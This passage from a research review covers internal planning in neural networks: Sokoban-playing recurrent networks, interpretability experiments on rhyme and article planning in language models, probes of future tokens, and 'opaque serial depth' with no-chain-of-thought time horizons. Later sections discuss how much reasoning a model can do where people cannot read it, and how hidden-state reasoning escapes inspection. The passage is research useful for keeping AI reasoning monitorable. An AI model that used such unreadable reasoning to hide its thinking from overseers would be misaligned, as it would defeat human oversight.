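Leela and the network trained on Stockfish's evaluations both learned from the output of a search, so they could have learned its results without learning to search. The Sokoban networks did not learn from a search. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes one that earned 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

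They studied the same architecture as Bush and colleagues, DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. A DRC network has a hidden state for every square of the board. Each layer updates a square's state using the current board, the square's previous state and the states of nearby squares. The main version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Its hidden states then carry over to the next move.

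This recurrence lets the network perform many more steps in sequence than a feed-forward network can in one pass. Leela's policy network starts afresh in every position and chooses a move in 15 layers. After ten moves, a DRC network has applied 90 layers, nine per move, to hidden states that it keeps updating. Its next move may depend on a plan it began forming at the start of the level.

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a feed-forward network on Sokoban. Although it had more than twice as many parameters as the DRC network, it solved only 59.4% of medium-difficulty levels, compared with the DRC network's 76.6%. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a feed-forward Sokoban network, so recurrence appears to help but not to be necessary.

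Bush and colleagues read a DRC network's plans using probes that needed only the hidden state at a single square. Adding the eight surrounding squares hardly improved the probes, so the network seems to store its plan for each square at that square. On hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. They left out the first five steps of each level, when the plan was still forming, so the result doesn't show that the network can build a 50-step plan before its first move.

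### Sending the agent the long way round

To test whether the network follows these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the hidden states along the short route, and its vector for a movement such as "down" at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success if the network then solved the level by the long route. They tried this on 200 levels for the agent's route and 200 for a box's route, and compared it with adding random vectors of similar strength.

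| Route changed | Directions added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | From the probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | From the probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

In several examples, the intervention changed both the next move and the rest of the decoded plan, which then matched the new route.

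Taufeeque and colleagues intervened in ordinary hard levels, where changing a plan is more difficult. Changing the planned direction of a box worked in 49.3% of cases on average. Many of the failed changes would have trapped the box. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted any success that did not immediately trap the box. The same test for the agent's direction gave only 20.7%, so the network's choices seem to depend more on where the boxes should go than on where the agent should walk. After the interventions stopped, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

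### Time to think

Guez and colleagues found that DRC networks solve more levels if they can process the opening position for several steps before moving. In Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments, six such steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, and the decoded plan became longer and more accurate during these steps. The network solved some levels only with the extra steps. Without them, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early on those levels, which can make a level unsolvable.

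The trained network also gained extra planning time on its own by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowered its score by 0.1 points. Most of these circles began within the first five steps of a level. Plans improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during the circles, compared with 0.60 at other times. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start of a level eliminated about 75% of the early circles.

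Taufeeque and colleagues then replaced each circle with as many thinking steps as it had moves. In at least 60% of levels, the agent followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more, so it had circled mainly to give the network time rather than to reach a useful position. The network still chose each move without written reasoning, but it had learned to use several moves to make a difficult decision.

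### Building a route from both ends

Bush and colleagues decoded plans after each pass through the layers to watch them form. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at once. This is parallel bidirectional search, which saves time because two halves of a route can meet in the middle.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network does this. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers per square, and many have a simple meaning. For example, one is high wherever a box will later move right. The researchers classified 59 of the 96 numbers as parts of the plan. Erasing what those 59 had stored from the previous move lowered the success rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 chosen at random from the 59 lowered it by 41.3%.

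Suppose a box must move four squares to the right. The network builds the route as follows:

1. It marks "right" at the box and next to the target.
2. Learned weights copy the mark one square forwards from the box and one square backwards from the target, and repeat this until the two parts meet.
3. If a wall blocks the way, it produces a negative value, which the same weights pass back along the route. This erases the last few steps and leaves room for another route.

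Other weights let a route turn a corner, but they are weaker, so the network tends to continue straight when it can. The weights that extend a route encode where a box ends up after a push, so they are part of a world model. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied them by 1.4, the network could maintain longer routes and solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

The network therefore works out its routes anew from single steps, like the learner that took the detour in the maze tests. This explains how it could change its plans when walls appeared during play.

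When two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Because obstacles weaken a route, this comparison takes some consequences into account, but a route's strength need not reflect how well it would turn out overall. In their earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a separate estimate of each plan's value and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several complete plans and choose the one with the best predicted result.

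## Looking inside language models for unwritten plans

In Sokoban, a researcher can work out a good route and then look for it inside the network. Most text has no single right continuation, so researchers have mostly studied rhymes and words like "an", where a later word limits what can come before it. Their interventions show that some language models choose words to suit a later one, usually within the same short phrase. Researchers disagree about how large a model must be to do this, partly because they define planning differently.

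### Two conditions for a plan

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word or idea that does two things:

- It causes the model to produce that word or idea further ahead than the next token (forward planning).
- It causes the model to write words that prepare for it (backward planning).

The model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 fails both conditions, even if a probe finds a representation of 6 when the model is about to write 4. Removing that representation would leave the 4 unchanged, because 4 follows from 2, so there is no backward planning. If the model works out each number from the one before, it will still write 6 after 4, so there is no forward planning either.

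Writing the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" may meet only the condition for forward planning. A model could already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation could stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called, whereas the article in "an accountant" depends on the noun.

### A rabbit at the end of the line

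This definition builds on an experiment that Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025 in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic commercial model, with the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To see how the model arrived at the rhyme, they used a type of transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate the model's MLPs. In its basic form, a transcoder computes

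z = f(W₁·h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂·z + b₂

where h is the hidden state that enters an MLP and ĥ approximates what the MLP puts out. The numbers in z are features, and as in a sparse autoencoder, only a few are active at a time. Ideally each stands for a single concept. Researchers can set a feature to zero or increase it while the model runs.

As Maar and colleagues recount, features for the planned rhyme were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed along with its ending, so this example meets both conditions. They could also make the model end the line with a word that didn't rhyme, such as "green", by injecting that word.

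*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) gives more details of the original study. Suppressing one word and injecting another had an effect only at the line break. The injected word appeared in 70% of 25 poems. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. Since Haiku's weights are not public, other groups could not repeat the experiment and turned to open models.

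### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. When a sentence called for "a", every model chose it more than 80% of the time. When a sentence called for "an", only the largest model chose "an" that often. The two smallest models always wrote "a", the more common article, and the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters fell in between.

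The smaller models could often compute what should come later in the text. In another task, the prompt was "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which the model should continue with "is 1". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could calculate the number but still produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen then looked for features that were active at the end of the prompt and represented the planned noun. Removing these features made "an" less likely, as it did for "accountant". Where a model had wrongly written "a", increasing the features to five times their usual strength made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Increasing random features did not help. These changes had little effect on sentences that called for "a", presumably because a model can write the more common article without using the noun.

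Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the direction for "accountant" just happens to resemble the direction for "an", so that increasing one directly increases the other. They increased the noun's features while holding all the other features fixed. This hurt the prediction of the article about as often as it helped, so the noun must work largely through other features, including ones that promote "a" or "an".

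The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, and writing "an" would just be starting it. Hanna and Ameisen find this explanation less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where they saw the same kind of planning.

They had less success with the Spanish articles "el" and "la". The planning features responded to the English version of the noun, which has no grammatical gender and so can't determine the article.

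### How much of a line rhymes depend on

The Qwen-3 models planned much less when they wrote couplets. The largest rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, but usually began the second line without planning how it would end. Near the end of that line, features that tracked the line's length made the model attend to the last word of the first line. The model then copied the sound it had to match, such as "-ayed", and picked a word with that sound.

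Hanna and Ameisen tested for planning by suppressing the original sound at the end of the first line and adding a different one. The larger models then ended the second line with the new sound up to about 40% of the time, which shows forward planning. The words in the middle of the line also changed, but this didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach. When the researchers removed the last word and let the model finish the line again, still steering it towards the new sound, it reached the new rhyme about as often from the original middle as from the changed one.

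Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model towards a new rhyme at a single position near the end of the first line. Most models then produced that rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one. For example, a model that had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing" wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "-ight".

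They also tested whether the earlier words in a line made its planned rhyme more likely. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, leaving something like "And stood for years, enduring every", and let the model finish it. All 23 models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, though the prompt didn't say that the line should rhyme. When the line had been written under steering, the models completed it with the new rhyme at similar rates.

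These results conflict less than they seem to. In the test by Hanna and Ameisen, the first line and the steering still pushed the model towards a rhyme, which could hide a small contribution from the middle of the second line. Maar and colleagues removed those influences, so their test could detect a weaker effect. A line can also pass their test if only its last few words prepare for the rhyme, as "in a golden" does for "light".

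There is some evidence that Qwen-3 plans short phrases. In a small minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features for a specific word that were active shortly before the model wrote it, such as a feature for "night" before "in the night". They then used such features to steer models as they continued children's stories. The models often included the word, and the larger ones more often built a suitable phrase around it. However, few continuations contained the word, prepared for it and also made sense.

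### Remembering a sound or planning a word

The last word of the first line sets the sound that the second line has to match. Steering the model at that word is a bit like giving it a different first line, so a change in the second line doesn't prove that the model had already selected an ending. It may have stored only the sound and retrieved it when needed. Steering at the line break is more informative because the line break has no sound of its own.

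In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui compared the two positions by patching. They took hidden states from a run on a line ending in "fear", for example, and copied them into a run on the same line ending in "fright". The table shows how often the model then rhymed with "fear" or the equivalent word in four other pairs, when they patched every layer at one position:

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
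|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3 27B used information stored at the line break. Patching the last word changed the model's rhyme up to about layer 30, after which patching the line break changed it instead. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer from the last word to the line break to five attention heads. Patching any one of them had no effect, but patching all five changed the rhyme in 46% of completions, compared with 63% for patching the whole hidden state at the best layer. Each percentage comes from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions each.

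Size alone doesn't explain the difference. Llama-3 70B is much larger than Gemma-3 27B but showed no such transfer. Maar and colleagues could also steer Gemma-2 9B at the line break, while Ma and Rui found no effect there in the larger Gemma-3 12B.

The transfer doesn't prove that the model had planned a word either, since the model might have copied only the sound to the line break. A model could also plan without using the line break, by choosing its rhyme halfway through the second line.

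Jacopin's experiments show how much the position of an intervention matters. In Gemma 2 2B, he suppressed features for the natural rhyme and added "around" at each position of the prompt in turn. The probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 at most positions but jumped to 0.457 at the last one. That position came right before the rhyming word, so the intervention changed only the model's choice of the next word, even though the result looked like the one from Haiku. In a correction from July 2026, Jacopin reported that the same intervention at the line break had no effect in either of the models he had studied.

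### Why the studies disagree about size

The studies disagree about whether models plan for "a" or "an" mostly because they set different tests. Maar and colleagues steered 23 models towards a different noun and found that the choice of article shifted in all of them. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a model reliably chose "an" without steering. Their interventions also worked on the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. These models had far fewer planning features active when they got "an" wrong than when they got it right. Apparently, they can use a planned noun to choose an article but don't always activate the noun strongly enough. Steering can supply the missing activation, so it may detect an ability that a small model seldom uses on its own.

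The studies also differ in what a plan has to contain. Hanna and Ameisen require a representation that causes a specific later word or concept, while Maar and colleagues also accept one that encodes a property of that word, such as its sound. A model that represents the rhyme sound "-ight" meets the looser definition even if it has not yet selected "night" or "light".

Neither group found a general planning mechanism. In Gemma-2 9B, Maar and colleagues identified two attention heads that carried 59 to 93% of the effect of steering in four couplets, but those heads contributed little when the model answered questions. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found different mechanisms for articles and rhymes. They suggest that models learn to plan separately for each kind of task, starting with those that reduce the training loss most.

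They also suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning, because it supplies the correct "an" even when the model would have written "a". The path-star task has the same problem. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output would have to continue from its mistake, which might encourage it to plan.

### Planning in code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked for plans in a programming task as well as a couplet. They counted the model as planning only if it had a feature that promoted a specific future token, and if suppressing that feature changed the next token, changed at least one token in between, and removed the future token from the output.

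Given the line about the carrot, Gemma-2 2B answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met the study's criteria. Features for "habit" mattered only just before the model wrote the word, so it had apparently improvised the rhyme.

They then studied 60 short programming problems that the model could solve. It planned in 13 and improvised in 11, and the results for the other 36 were unclear. One of the 13 was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. The model wrote a sorting command with an extra instruction that contained this index. Eight tokens before the 1, when the model was about to write a comma, a feature promoting "1" was already active. Suppressing it made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

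This is good evidence that something about the later instruction affected the comma. But the feature may have represented the whole task of sorting by the second element, which the prompt had already described, so it's hard to tell a plan to write "1" from a memory of the request. Nainani and colleagues also found features that promoted a future token along with several unrelated tokens.

### What probes can read

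Without an intervention, a probe's success may reflect breadcrumbs (features the model computes for the current token that also happen to help predict later ones) rather than a plan. The best baseline therefore depends on what else could predict the probe's target.

In a 2025 study, Dong and colleagues asked models to write stories, then used probes on the prompt's hidden states to predict features of the stories. They treated these predictions as evidence of planning, but Hanna and Ameisen disagree. For example, a sad ending is predictable from a request for a sad story, so a probe should at least do better than a classifier given only the prompt's text.

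Ma and Rui used a stronger baseline for rhymes. The rhyming word came eight tokens after the line break on average, so they compared their probes with ones that predicted ordinary text eight tokens ahead. The rhyme probes did far better. In the largest model of each family, they also did clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. But patching the line break barely affected Qwen3 32B or Llama-3 70B, which means these models didn't rely on the rhyme information that a probe could read there.

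In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) probed models as they wrote out their reasoning. When a task required several dependent steps, such as counting a digit in a sequence and deciding whether the total was even or odd, the probes could reliably read the final answer only near the end. The probes also predicted individual tokens less accurately the further ahead those tokens were, and could not reliably estimate the length of the reasoning from the hidden states.

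Some early states contained a rough idea of the answer, particularly for questions that depended more on meaning than calculation. Xu and colleagues used this to skip the written reasoning for 16.2% of questions in a common-sense test and 12.4% in a broad knowledge test, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.03.

These early predictions were less accurate than the answers models gave when told to respond without reasoning, so the probes don't measure the most a model can compute internally. A model that will write out its steps has little need to compute the answer early, and may start only when the answer is required. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues likewise found that how far ahead a model's internal representations extend depends on the task.

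*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) uses probes to make predictions much further ahead. The probes use the hidden states of two coding agents to predict properties that the program will have after later edits. The study tested distances of up to 50 steps. A distance is within an agent's "programming horizon" if a probe does better than chance there. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random case with the property than to one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.50, and probes trained on shuffled labels also scored 0.50.

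The test with shuffled labels shows that the probes didn't succeed merely by memorising their training data. But programs change gradually and some tasks are harder than others, so a probe for whether a program passes its tests, for example, could predict failure 20 steps later just by detecting a difficult task or a program that already fails. A useful comparison would be a predictor given only the task and the program's current properties. If probes on the hidden states predict better than that, the hidden states contain more specific information about the agent's future edits.

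### Swapping a planned word in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic researchers returned to rhymes in July 2026 with a simpler tool than transcoders. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small change in the hidden state at one layer would affect the final layer at the same position and later ones. They average this over a thousand pieces of text:

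J = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)], for all positions t′ ≥ t

Multiplying a hidden state by J and then by the model's output weights gives a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the hidden state generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later. The method also gives a direction for each token. To swap two tokens, the researchers measure how much of each token's direction the hidden state contains and exchange the two amounts, leaving the rest of the hidden state unchanged.

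Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the method found "fight" inside the model, which then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light" inside the model, it wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight". Changing the planned ending therefore also changed the word before it, much as information about a later move affects Leela's first move in chess.

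This example meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, but the word that changed comes right before the rhyme. The researchers also made the swap at every position, so the experiment doesn't show when the choice of "morning" began to depend on "light".

A comparison of methods by Gurnee and colleagues suggests that some earlier searches may have missed plans. Their method found planned rhymes much more reliably than the logit lens, which Nainani and colleagues had used to decide which features promoted a future token. If a model represents a future word in a form that the logit lens can't detect, the criteria used by Nainani and colleagues would miss it.

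Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest of these directions at each position, except those for tokens the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5 then wrote much worse sonnets than the smaller, unmodified Claude Haiku 4.5, but it could still classify text almost as well as before. Translation and summarising also suffered, so the drop can't be attributed to planning alone.

### Choosing between actions

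In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to choose between A and B with a single character. The prompt listed its past choices, ending with A. It also stated that the latest outcome had made the model happy or sad, and instructed it to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch. The hidden states at the end of the prompt contained directions for words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped these directions between the two versions, the model's answer flipped in both.

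The model thus used an unwritten strategy to choose an action immediately. But the prompt had already given the outcome of the last choice, so the model only had to apply a rule such as "repeat what went well" and didn't have to predict what A or B would lead to.

A few language models have represented more than one possible continuation. Haiku had features for both "rabbit" and "habit". In one programming problem, Nainani and colleagues found that the version of Gemma-2 2B without instruction training promoted both a "2" that belonged in the correct formula and a minus sign that led to a wrong one. Suppressing the minus sign made the model write the correct formula. As with the two good lines in Leela's puzzles, this shows that the continuations competed, but not that the model compared where they led.

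Most of this research concerns a single planned word, such as a rhyme, which has few consequences beyond the line it ends. To run the two-route test of comparison on a language model, researchers would need a task where each action leads to a different result that the prompt doesn't state. None of the language model experiments described here includes that test.

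## How much reasoning fits before the first written word

Planning a rhyme means choosing one word in advance. A longer plan needs steps that depend on one another, and these have to fit within the model's layers. Complexity theory gives rough bounds on how much fits, and researchers also measure it by how long people need to answer questions that a model answers immediately. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did far better on this measure than earlier models, and the cause is still unclear.

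### A chain of look-ups

Suppose that each room in a building contains a note naming the next room to visit:

2→7, 4→9, 7→5, 9→2; start in room 4 and follow four notes

A network can find the answer, room 5, by following the notes in order. The first layer finds the entry for 4 and reads 9, but no layer can look up 9 until an earlier one has found it. The second layer then reads 2, the third reads 7 and the fourth reads 5. This method needs at least one layer per note, so a chain with more notes than the model has layers will not fit into one forward pass. With written reasoning, the model could write "9" and continue from there.

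A network can also follow many notes at once. In the first round, the entry for 4 reads the entry for 9 and stores 2, two notes ahead. At the same time, the entry for 2 reads the entry for 7 and stores 5. In the second round, the entry for 4 reads the entry for 2 and stores 5, four notes ahead. Each further round doubles the distance, so ten rounds cover 1,024 notes.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

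Theorists usually study what happens as the input grows. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can only solve problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve for inputs of any length. Graph connectivity, the problem of determining whether any path leads from one point to another, is probably not in this class. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) explains that, under common but unproven conjectures, no transformer of fixed depth can solve it for every input length. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) notes that the same probably holds for working out whether a long logical formula is true.

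The outlook changes if the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input length, as the doubling trick would suggest. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* proves that a transformer with d layers can solve connectivity for every input of length n as long as

n ≤ 2^((d − 20)/2)

With 32 layers this covers inputs of up to 64 tokens, and with 40 layers up to 1,024. Every two extra layers double the maximum length. Fixed depth therefore becomes a barrier at very long inputs, and a large model could in principle solve a sizeable connectivity problem in a single pass.

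Planning under uncertainty looks harder. In a Markov decision process, each action leads to several possible states with known probabilities, and the planner has to choose actions that do well on average. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) cite a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis which implies that, under widely believed conjectures, even circuits of logarithmic depth cannot solve this problem in general. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass. The result concerns how the depth needed in the worst case grows with the size of the problem, so a network could still look a few moves ahead in a small problem.

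These theorems also don't show whether training finds a solution that a network could represent. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which leading language models were almost perfect at connectivity on small graphs, but transformers had more trouble learning the task as the graphs grew.

### The longest path that nobody can read

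Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of operations a model can carry out between points that people can read. In an ordinary language model, these points are the tokens. Opaque serial depth is an alternative to counting layers, which is a crude way to compare models because designers disagree about what counts as a layer.

To calculate the depth, they break the computation into operations that each take at most two numbers. Adding eight numbers then takes three steps instead of seven, because separate pairs can be added at the same time. One of their examples is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first hidden layer takes two steps, a multiplication and an activation function. The second takes four because it also has to sum four numbers, and the output takes three, so the depth is at most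 9.

Formally, the depth of a function f is

depth(f) = the smallest value, over all allowed circuits that compute f, of the circuit's longest path

The allowed circuits must be of reasonable size, since otherwise a gigantic table of answers would count as a way to compute f. Finding the true minimum is practically impossible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds. For Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, the bound is

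4370 + 8 log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps. At the longest text each model accepts, the bound is 4,490 for this model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version.

Recurrence can raise the depth enormously. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the width of the hidden state, and K is the number of reasoning steps that a model passes on as hidden states instead of text:

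| Design | How opaque depth grows |
|---|---|
| Transformer that writes readable tokens | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent blocks that pass a state from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
| Chain of thought made of hidden states | K × L × (log T + log D) |
| Stored hidden states that later queries can read and update | No limit set by L, T or D |

A model as deep as Gemma 3 1B that took 1,000 hidden reasoning steps would have an opaque depth of about 4.5 million. The Sokoban networks gain depth in a similar way when they carry hidden states from one move to the next.

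A looped transformer is a milder case. It runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, so its depth is the depth of one loop times the number of loops. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

With 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, this comes to 5,160. Running the layers twice would double it to 10,320, but doubling the width would raise it only to 5,400. Companies have mostly made their models larger without making them much deeper. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth in open models has grown slowly, and that no open model with a written chain of thought exceeds 17,000.

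Opaque depth depends on which intermediate results count as readable. DiffusionGemma produces a block of text by revising it over as many as 48 passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that its opaque depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if nobody can read what passes from one revision to the next, but 1.1 times if people can. Sheffield and colleagues propose a rule for deciding this before training. They count text as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, and if the model's designers haven't turned the tokens into a code for something else. Under this rule even a garbled chain of thought counts as readable, so a low opaque depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the model's reasoning.

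### Training the written steps into the layers

A model may use its layers poorly until it is trained to use them better. In 2024, Deng, Choi and Shieber described a method called implicit chain of thought. They first trained a model to write out every reasoning step, then deleted the steps from the training text one token at a time and kept training until the model gave only the answer. This moves more of the reasoning into the layers the model already has. As Sheffield and colleagues point out, it doesn't increase opaque depth, because the forward pass is as long as before.

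Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* that a version of this method works for a form of parity, a problem that gradient-based training handles badly. The model must determine whether the number of 1s among k of the n input bits is odd or even, without being told which k bits count.

The written solution combines the relevant bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. With 16 relevant bits there are eight results at the first level, then four, then two, and finally the answer. Training has one stage per level:

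1. The training text shows all 15 results, and the first layer learns to combine the correct pairs of bits.
2. Zeros replace the eight first-level results. The second layer now has to combine values that the first layer computes internally.
3. Zeros also replace the four results at the second level, and the third layer learns the next combination.
4. Zeros replace everything except the answer, which the fourth layer learns to produce.

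According to the theorem, a transformer with log₂ k layers learns the task in log₂ k stages, from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with n. In an experiment with 30 bits, 16 of them relevant, a four-layer network reached 100% accuracy. The loss jumped each time a level disappeared and soon fell back to nearly zero. In the trained network, each layer's attention concentrated on the two values it had to combine.

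The proof relies on several conditions, none of which ordinary language model training provides. The designers set by hand which layer updates which positions, and a special attention mask stops each position from reading results at its own level or above. They round the attention weights to whole numbers after every update so that later stages don't disturb the layers already trained. The theorem also requires that k be a power of two and that the intermediate steps be known in advance.

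Parity is also convenient because the model always combines the same positions. The network in the proof attends based on position alone. In the chain of rooms, where to look next depends on the last answer, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Planning is closer to the chain of rooms, because which consequence matters next depends on the action being considered.

The zeros matter too, because they leave the network as many positions as the written solution had. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) analyses a more compact arrangement, also for parity, in which one special token replaces a whole level of written steps. The token's learned input is the same for every question, so it can't contain the missing results, and the network has to compute them in its hidden states.

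### Blank tokens and repeated questions

Filler tokens, such as the padding zeros in Wu and colleagues' multiplication task, give a model extra positions but no information. Huang and colleagues cite proofs that such tokens let a transformer of fixed depth compute more, because they provide scratch space for parallel work.

Extra positions also help a frontier model, but only on some problems. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes tests in which researchers added a count (1, 2, 3 and so on) after the question as filler and still required an immediate answer. Without the count, Astra solved 77.1% of a set of competition mathematics problems. Counting to 10 raised this by 2.1 percentage points, to 100 by 9.5, to 500 by 12.4 and to 1,000 by 11.6. Filler made no difference on look-up chains, where Astra already had a perfect score, and counting to 10 lowered its score on numerical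 questions about strategic scheming by 14.2 points.

Repeating the question should also help in principle. A language model's attention reads only earlier positions, so in the list of rooms the entry for 4 cannot read the entry for 9, which comes later. If the prompt contains the list twice, every entry in the second copy can read the whole first copy and store a destination two notes ahead. Entries in a third copy could read the second and store a destination four notes ahead. But each round still needs a later layer than the one before, so repetition and filler let a model do more work in parallel but don't increase the number of dependent steps its layers allow.

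### Measuring reasoning in human minutes

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff summarise *Think Fast*, a June 2026 paper they wrote with 18 colleagues. The team tested 14 leading models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. The questions covered mathematics, coding, knowledge, tool use and topics relevant to safety. Prompts and restrictions on the output format stopped the models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

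The researchers then estimated how long each question takes a person who has a calculator, paper and pencil but no language model. They had recorded times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. For the rest, they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate the time and showed it examples of human times. To get a model's time horizon, they fitted a curve that in effect has the form

log[p / (1 − p)] = −a × log(t / h)

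where p is the model's chance of success on a question that takes people time t, and a is how steeply success falls as questions get longer. At t = h the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the horizon.

GPT-5.5's horizon without written reasoning was about 3 minutes, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Such horizons had doubled every 373 days since 2019 (95% interval 167 to 691). An earlier study by the evaluation group METR found that the horizon of agents that write out their reasoning doubled every 182 days on software tasks. Ward and colleagues attribute most progress since GPT-4 to written reasoning.

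The team also measured difficulty without human times. An older reasoning model, o3-mini, tried each question eight times, and they recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a correct attempt. GPT-5.5 could immediately answer, with 50% accuracy, questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and this token count had doubled every 437 days. The two measures have different weaknesses but show a similar trend. The team extended that trend to reach a median forecast of a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

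### A jump with GPT-6 Astra

Within months, Astra had passed the time horizon forecast for 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. At the earlier doubling rate, growth from 3 minutes would have taken about 2.4 years to reach 15 minutes and about 3.8 years to reach 40.

The UK AI Security Institute found a similar jump on a separate set of competition mathematics problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the institute's figures as 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The institute warned that Astra's figure might be too high if some of the problems were in the model's training data.

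The broader estimate is rough because many of the questions were too easy for Astra, which scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. Fitting the usual curve to the short-answer questions gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, but with few hard questions left, the data barely determined where success would fall to 50%. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks that take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every task. This lowered the horizon to 18.7 minutes. With only three imaginary benchmarks, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, the estimate was 43 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had practically solved gave 9.2 minutes.

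The 18.7-minute figure also sounds more reliable than it is, because it is based on a 50% success threshold. On the same curve, Astra reaches 80% success only on questions that take people about 1.5 minutes.

Raw scores don't depend on any of these assumptions. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its average score was 19.5 points higher. The table also gives its median estimated horizon on each task:

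| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
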